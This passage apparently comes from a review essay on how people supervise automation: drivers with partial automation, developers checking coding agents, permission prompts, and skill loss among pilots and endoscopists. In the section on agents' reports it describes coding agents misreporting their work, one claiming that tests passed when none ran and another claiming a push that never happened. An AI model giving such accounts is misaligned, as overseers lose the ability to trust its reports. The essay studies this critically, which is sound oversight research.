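The two reviews conflict less than these figures suggest. The 2014 review based its workload average on ratings, drew mainly on simulators, and grouped together all cars that controlled both speed and steering, including some that did not require the driver to watch the road all the time. Vasta and Biondi included only systems that required constant watching, which may use up much of the effort that drivers save by not steering. The older review also found that automation improved situation awareness when drivers had a reason or instructions to look for things around them, and worsened it when they were doing something else.

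### Drivers over a month

Most of the studies in the 2025 review lasted between a few minutes and three hours. There were hints in several of them that experience matters. In a road study by Stapel and colleagues, for instance, only drivers who had used driving automation before reported less workload with it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, recorded drivers for a month as they used a Volvo with automated steering and speed control. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The second ratio does not show how often they did so, because people rarely take both hands off the wheel when steering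 manually.

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab later studied 29 more Volvo drivers in three groups. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation than without it. Two of the groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's rate stayed steady, but its members were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the automation. That group had newer software with changed attention reminders, but IIHS had also recruited only frequent highway drivers for it, so the comparison can't show whether the new reminders worked.

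*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) shows how drivers adapt to reminders of this kind in Tesla's Autopilot. The researchers lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, the car monitored attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent alert. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts.

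| Week | Alerts that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them, and how to stop the alert quickly. The last two columns, read alone, could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the drivers had become more attentive. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel around the silent alerts rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also spent more of that time looking off the road and doing other things. They stopped 126 of the alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

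The sensor was a poor measure of attention. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts, so most alerts were false alarms by the car's own rule. By the fourth week the figure had fallen to 43 percent because drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more often, so a larger share of the alerts were correct.

This study has some weaknesses common in close observation. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the last column largely describes one person. Mueller and colleagues analysed video only from ten seconds before each alert sequence to ten seconds after it, which leaves out most of the driving, and they made no comparison with manual driving. The drivers also averaged less than 1,000 miles with Autopilot on, far too little to measure crashes. IIHS notes that shorter lapses of attention should be safer than long ones, but if they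 become frequent enough, the attentive moments between them may be of little use.

### Agents' reports on their own work

A driver can look up and see the road, but a developer who gives a job to an AI agent and comes back later usually starts with the agent's own summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full reviews, and examines how much of an agent's work its summary covers.

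The data came from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. The software that runs the agent logs every file the agent reads or changes and every command it executes. The agent does not write this log, so the log can serve as a check on the agent's final report.

To compare the two, the researchers had a language model split each report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. A language model tried to match the rest, about half of the claims. Each claim could match at most one action. On average, the claims covered 9.4 percent of the actions in a session.

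The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the list is mostly correct and includes most of the kinds of action in the log. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the "action surface".

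Both figures partly reflect how short the reports are. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report had four claims. Four claims that match one action each can cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions, even if one of them truthfully describes changes to a dozen files. Likewise, a list of four correct actions compared with a log of 59 scores only

F1 = (2 × 4) / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13.

A report can therefore score low and still include everything the developer needed. She would want to know if the agent deleted files, but probably not which files it opened along the way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands of a type that can be hard or impossible to undo, 0.3 percent of all actions, but did not work out how many of these the agents reported. That figure would be more useful to a supervisor than the average for all actions.

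The automatic method failed at judging whether the claims were true. The researchers checked 99 of the harder claims by hand and found support in the log for 36 percent of them, while the language model had accepted 67 percent. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that about a third of all claims lacked support. The hand-checked claims don't show the overall rate either, because they were not a random sample, but they include some worrying cases. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had not run any. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command.

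The study also compared the reports with the agents' earlier stated plans. When an agent did what it had planned, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). A developer who approves a plan and later checks the report against it may therefore find that the two agree even though the agent did something else.

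In a plant or cockpit, the operator's instruments are at least partly separate from the controller. If an autopilot is set to the wrong altitude, the altimeter still shows the actual altitude. An agent's report comes from the same language model that did the work, so a mistake in the work can reappear in the report. If an agent reports "all tests pass" when no tests ran, a developer cannot discover the error by reading the report more carefully. She has to look at the log or run the tests herself, and the report gives her no reason to do so. Longer reports would raise the 9 percent figure without solving this problem.

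### Which actions people want to approve

Supervisors can also ask an agent to stop for permission before it acts. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated each from 1 to 5. The students risked little because the controlled study used made-up documents and a test email account.

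| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was the agent sending the email without showing it to them first. One student objected even after telling the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", where the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without permission. They suggest that people want control over actions that others will see and that can't be undone, more than over high-stakes tasks.

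The evidence for that last point is thin. The researchers had classed the submission check as a high-stakes, irreversible task, but the agent only identified the file without submitting it. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent did something irreversible that affected another person. It had the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may have come from the email itself. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate irreversibility from the other differences between the tasks. The ratings do support the more modest claim that one level of trust or one permission setting for the whole agent would not have suited these students.

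The students wanted to be asked for permission, but people who are asked all the time mostly say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of whole plans. The high approval rate for single actions doesn't prove that users were careless, because a careful user should also approve nearly every request if nearly all the actions are safe. Anthropic needed an experiment to find out whether users were checking the requests.

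One company's research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a special test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

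This is strong evidence that frequent requests for approval offer little protection, at least when people have nothing of their own at stake. It is weaker evidence that auto mode supervises better, because Anthropic was announcing auto mode as its new default and its comparison covered only dangerous commands. Users also need to know the false alarm rate, or how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which the announcement does not give. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

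### Supervision inside one company's logs

Anthropic has also described how people supervise its agent over longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

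Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, because a user who approves every step can reject a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs that go wrong more often, as the company acknowledges, and the logs don't record when someone should have interrupted. If experienced users' agents made three times as many mistakes but those users interrupted less than twice as often, their supervision would be worse.

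Anthropic's own engineers remain involved in most of their work with Claude Code. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they used its models in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent. Claude Code completed about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input, up from 10 six months earlier. Between August and December 2025, the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

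Fewer interventions are a good sign if the agent has improved, but people also intervene less when they stop checking. The success rate is some evidence against the second explanation, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic used its own model to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Its researchers also relied on the model to classify customer conversations, because privacy rules prevented them from reading the conversations themselves.

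Anthropic has far more data on users of its agent than any outside researcher could collect. The data can show how those users' habits change, but not how people supervise other agents. Most of it concerns programming, where users can often run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer who receives a contract from an agent has no equivalent test. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's analyses, and a company that sells an agent has an interest in finding that people can safely leave it alone. Public collections of sessions, such as the one used by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, are smaller, but other researchers can use them to check the results.

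### Who uses the automation, and when

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, while the students in the OpenClaw study had 45 minutes. Only long observation can reveal habits that take weeks to form, such as the timing that Tesla drivers learned. But the effects of automation are hard to isolate when people decide for themselves when to switch it on.

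Suppose drivers look away 20 percent of the time on motorways and 10 percent in town, whether or not the automation is on. If 90 percent of automated driving takes place on motorways but only 30 percent of manual driving does, drivers will look away 19 percent of the time with automation and 13 percent without it. The automation seems to increase looking away by almost half, although it has no effect. The later Volvo study avoided this error by comparing only highway driving, but it couldn't rule out other explanations, such as drivers turning on the automation when they are tired or already want to use their phones.

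Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has the same problem. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Developers may approve each step by hand because their work is riskier. Similarly, people who reach 750 sessions with an agent presumably found it useful, so their habits may differ from those of beginners for reasons other than experience.

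Experimenters avoid these problems by deciding who uses the automation and when, but this can change behaviour. In a study by Cooper and colleagues that Vasta and Biondi review, 30 people drove for six to eight weeks. The drivers did more side activities in either mode when the researchers told them which mode to use than when they could choose. Vasta and Biondi call it the only study in their review that gave drivers this choice. However, their table includes recordings of up to a year or more, and those drivers presumably could choose too.

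A compromise is to give randomly chosen people access to the automation and let them decide whether to use it. Researchers would compare everyone who had access, including those who never switched it on, with everyone who did not, so that personal choices could not distort the result. Tesla could do this through the remote software updates it already makes, and Anthropic could have introduced its new default for a random half of its users first.

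## Studies of skill loss after long use of automation

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who leave a task to automation would get worse at doing it by hand, which researchers call deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. This definition excludes a pilot who never learned to navigate without a computer. It also excludes an operator who takes over badly because she wasn't paying attention, since she might do well with a minute's warning. To show deskilling, researchers need to compare how well people did the task before they had the automation with how well they do it now without it.

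### Airline pilots

Instrument flying combines several skills, which fade at different rates. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

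Computers do much of the work of flying an airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a programmed route.

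The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each of two hand-flown conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions. Only two pilots said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows which control movements to make.

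With so few pilots, Casner and colleagues could easily have missed a real decline. They also counted only errors of more than 300 feet or 10 knots, so they would not have detected a slight loss of precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), concluded that automation does erode airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer and deal with three faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the usual warnings.

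| Error | Pilots (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course | 4 |
| Misplaced the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more | 7 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 |
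| Followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off | 15 |

Only one pilot navigated the whole arrival, approach and climb without an error. Nearly all of them still remembered how to tune the radio equipment, but they failed to keep checking the chart and working out what came next. When instruments were faulty, the pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the altimeter or heading indicator with the working instruments. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times during the airspeed failure, the same kind of fault that preceded the loss of Air France 447.

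Nobody had tested these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at these tasks. The test was also harder than a normal flight, because most of the pilots did not know the airport and the copilot had instructions not to offer advice. The 1971 study measured its pilots' skill at the start, but those pilots then stopped flying altogether. The two studies make it likely that thinking skills fade faster than hand-flying skills, but they don't show how much of the loss is due to automation.

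Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing. During the simulator session, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea, but daydreaming during the session may also have caused errors directly, without any loss of skill.

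### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. As a baseline, the researchers took examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced. They compared these with examinations done on days without AI in the three months after.

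The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

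The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are more than twice as common in people over 60. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age and still found a clear drop, but they divided age only into under 60 and over. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

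The results with AI are another reason to suspect that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A randomised trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have been about 34 percent if nothing else had changed. A change in patients would lower the rate both with and without AI, but deskilling could too, if doctors searched less carefully even when using the software.

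Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may have been tired, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen much if they had previously spent the extra time on screening.

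*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also reports a less convincing objection, that other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20 percent, about the same proportion as the main measure, though the fall just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas found did not change, but these were rare and may be easier to see.

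A bigger weakness is that the drop was uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

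Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged more than 27 years of experience, and Osmani doubted that three months could erase it. They also still did 648 diagnostic examinations without AI, compared with 795 before, so they are unlikely to have been out of practice. It seems more likely that their habits changed, since a doctor who gets used to the software marking growths may search less actively when it is off.

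In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does well and focus on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

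### Colonoscopy without the AI again

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (Poland) or a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (Norway). The odds ratio compares unassisted examinations before and after the introduction of AI, and a figure below 1 means detection got worse.

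| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later | Odds ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian doctors did not get significantly worse. Among the experienced ones, the interval rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. This pattern fits a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill.

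The studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small polyps, the kind AI mostly helps to find. The less experienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, and what they learned could hide any loss of skill. No group went without AI throughout, so it is unclear how much these doctors would have improved without it.

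A three-year study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found that detection without AI did not decline after half of the examination rooms got the software. But the doctors also had three years to improve, which could have hidden a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same researchers wrote that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, patients and methods to allow definite conclusions.

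### Experiments with random assignment

Random assignment would remove most of these rival explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 1,222 people recruited online solved problems with or without an AI assistant that gave the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

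| Experiment | Correct after AI help | Correct without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in Liu and colleagues' first experiment is probably too large. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap fell to 6 points.

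The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Their scores fell by 11 points from the first test to the last, while the scores of those who asked for hints rose by 5. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In that experiment, people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, but people who find puzzles hard may ask for more help.

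*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a longer trial with similar results, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tutor for mathematics practice to some of about a thousand high-school students. Students with the tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.

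In these trials, people who got answers from AI tended to do worse afterwards than people who worked without it. The trials provide much less evidence about deskilling. The students were still learning mathematics, so they mostly failed to gain a skill. Liu and colleagues' participants already knew some fractions, but ten minutes is too short a time to forget them. They probably did worse because they had practised less or were less willing to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers. None of these experiments randomly assigned qualified professionals to months of work with or without automation.

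The evidence that long use of AI erodes professionals' skills is thin. A review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Outside medicine, *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) cites a 2023 case study of skill erosion at an accounting firm. Surveys that compare heavy and light users at a single moment do not establish that anyone's skill has declined, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. Some writers still treat deskilling as established, and they may turn out to be right. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it.

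### Why the question is hard to settle

A convincing study would measure professionals' unassisted work, randomly give some of them the automation, and measure everyone's unassisted work again months or years later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4 to 25.4 percent, half the drop in the Polish study, it would need about 3,400 unassisted examinations in each of the two groups compared. The experienced Norwegians did just over 1,000 in each period. The study would actually need more than 3,400 per group, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

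Studying skills that take years to fade requires years of follow-up. Equipment and patients change during that time, and few employers will withhold useful automation from half of their staff for that long. Once everyone has the automation, there is also no baseline for comparison. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about hand-flying assumes pilots once mastered the skill, so it may not apply to a generation that trains with less hand-flying.

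If researchers remove the automation without warning for the final test, they measure surprise as well as skill. If they announce the test, people may practise for it or try harder than they would at work. Testing the same people often would show when a skill begins to fade, but every test is also practice and could prevent the loss the researchers are trying to measure. To distinguish a lost skill from a changed habit, researchers could let people work without the automation for a few days before testing them again. An old habit should come back quickly, while a lost skill would take longer to relearn.

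## Experiments on displays, training and adaptive automation

Operators who have stopped checking their automation, or have lost practice, may handle its failures badly. Designers and employers can try to prevent this by improving displays, training operators on failures, making them form their own judgment before they see the computer's output, or programming the automation to return tasks to them from time to time. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly in short experiments.

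### Showing what the automation is doing

A transparent display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator who can see that a controller is opening a valve doesn't have to work it out later from falling pressure, and she can intervene sooner if the valve should stay shut.

"Transparent" can also mean nearly the opposite. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, explain that engineers who build remote manipulators or computer networks call a system transparent when its users can forget it is there. They discuss MCAS, the system involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as an example.

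Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparent displays in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when the displays showed the activity of small automatic devices in the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, automation carried out procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not recur.

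One possible reason is that small devices hide more. A controller that keeps a leaking tank at the right level conceals the leak, as Bainbridge warned, and a display of how much the controller is compensating would reveal it. Crews already know the steps of a written procedure, so they may learn little from watching automation carry them out. A display of an AI agent's steps might be more informative, because the agent chooses them itself. But the third experiment changed the kind of display as well as the kind of automation, so its displays may just have been worse.

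A well-known model of transparency from US military research has three levels. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the first level as covering the automation's goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the expected outcome and its uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of this model in 2020 and found that performance sometimes improved with each level and sometimes didn't, workload mostly did not change significantly, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Experimenters had also put different information at the same level, so it is hard to say whether the mixed results were due to the model or to particular displays.

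Many other experiments concern automated advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and made people depend more on the automation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people got better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also cites studies that found no benefit, and one in which transparency made people agree with the automation too readily.

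Explanations can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching an aid's mistakes, and a measure of overall accuracy can hide the second effect. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 80 percent of its correct advice and reject half of its wrong advice, so they make 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95 percent of the correct advice but reject only 30 percent of the wrong advice, so they make 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 correct decisions.

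Pharmer and colleagues tested two ways of explaining an aid. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions, and the aid recommended the right direction in 28 of 32 cases. In an earlier study, students had followed a similar aid only 71 percent of the time. They were especially reluctant to follow advice to turn left, because the rules of navigation they had learned favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. For the new experiment, the researchers built those rules into the aid's calculations and told the students so beforehand. Compliance rose and performance improved. But the aid had changed, and students may have followed it more often because its advice now matched the rules more closely.

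The second experiment was a cleaner test because only half of the students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Seeing it did not help them.

### Showing the physical limits of the process

Ecological displays focus on the process instead of the automation, and show the physical constraints the process has to obey. A conventional control-room display is a diagram of pipes, pumps and valves with readings beside them. Suppose 100 kilograms of water flow into a tank every second and 90 flow out. The tank should gain 10 kilograms a second, so a steady level means there is a leak or a faulty sensor. An operator using the conventional diagram has to compare the three readings and do the sum herself. An ecological display can show the balance of mass and energy as a shape that becomes lopsided when the figures don't add up.

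Ordinary alarms detect only the faults that someone anticipated. Ecological displays are based on the conservation of mass and energy, which applies during any fault, so they should be most useful for faults that nobody anticipated.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested this with six licensed crews in a simulator of their own type of nuclear plant. The turbine operator in each crew used a conventional display, an improved version of it and an ecological one. Plant procedures covered the faults in only half of the scenarios. A process expert scored each operator separately for the periods before and after the first alarm.

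The ecological display had a marked advantage only when operators were watching for an unanticipated fault before any alarm had sounded. It made no difference once they were responding to the fault, although Lau and colleagues had expected it to help most with problem solving. Earlier detection could still be valuable because it gives the crew more time. But the evidence comes from six operators, and because there were six scenarios and three displays, each operator apparently faced only one unanticipated fault per display. The expert who scored the operators could presumably also see which display they were using.

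Designers have tried similar ideas in cars. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes a display by Seppelt and Lee that continuously showed drivers the gap to the car ahead and how fast it was closing. The display let drivers see when adaptive cruise control was approaching its limits, and it proved beneficial. In a simulator study by Price and colleagues, the car indicated how capable its steering was by keeping more or less tightly to the centre of the lane, and drivers' trust changed accordingly.

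### Practising with failures

Skitka's experiments on automated advice showed that telling people an aid can fail has a limited effect. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether letting people see an aid fail works better. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some had experienced a few of the aid's failures during training, while the rest had only been told that it could make mistakes. The researchers measured complacency directly, by comparing the information each participant looked up with the information needed to verify the aid's diagnosis.

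Participants generally checked too little, but those who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more. When the aid later gave wrong advice, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, although some who had checked too little did not follow it. With only 24 participants, the experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training also reduces the number of people who follow wrong advice, which employers would most want to know.

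A laboratory experiment also cannot show how well the effect lasts at work. An operator who has seen several failures in an afternoon of training will expect more of them, but after months of correct advice she will learn that they are rare, and she may then check as little as before. An airline can repeat the training in a simulator every few months, but Cabrall and colleagues point out that car owners are not used to that kind of schedule. They also cite a 1991 study in which practice reduced the decline in vigilance, but did less for older people, who are among the main intended users of automated cars.

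### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the computer's answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. Researchers have therefore proposed a technique called cognitive forcing, in which people must commit to their own answer before they see the computer's.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it with 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a picture of the sound on the screen. Half saw an AI system's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the AI's.

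The researchers told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate in validation tests. They then controlled its answers so that its reliability fell over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90 percent to 60, 50 and then 0.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

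That reversal amounts to little more than one heart sound in ten, and a simple test based on the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.09 for the last block alone. The significant result (p = 0.037) was that the difference between the groups varied across the four blocks. The trial therefore does not support cognitive forcing, but it provides only weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm.

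In the last block, cognitive forcing could hardly have worked as intended. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with every correct first judgement and agreed with every incorrect one. A correct first judgement therefore helped only if the person kept it. The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but participants became less confident in them and gave up some correct ones after seeing the AI's. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked about changes.

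Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first standard when the AI was good, because they were 81 percent accurate with its help and it was 90 percent accurate alone. They failed the second in the later blocks, when their accuracy with the AI was lower than the judge-first group's accuracy without it.

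In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which the researchers intended as an extra clue that the system was broken. As a result, it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from the mismatched pictures and how much from the wrong advice. The AI also deteriorated far faster than many real systems would. A physician would probably find a slower decline harder to notice, but hospitals and developers could look for it in the results of many patients, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend.

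### Handing work back and forth

Adaptive automation takes on more or less of the work depending on the situation or the operator's state. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. Researchers there found that a pilot and a computer could come into conflict even when each chose a reasonable course of action. They began to question why each task should be permanently assigned to either the pilot or the computer.

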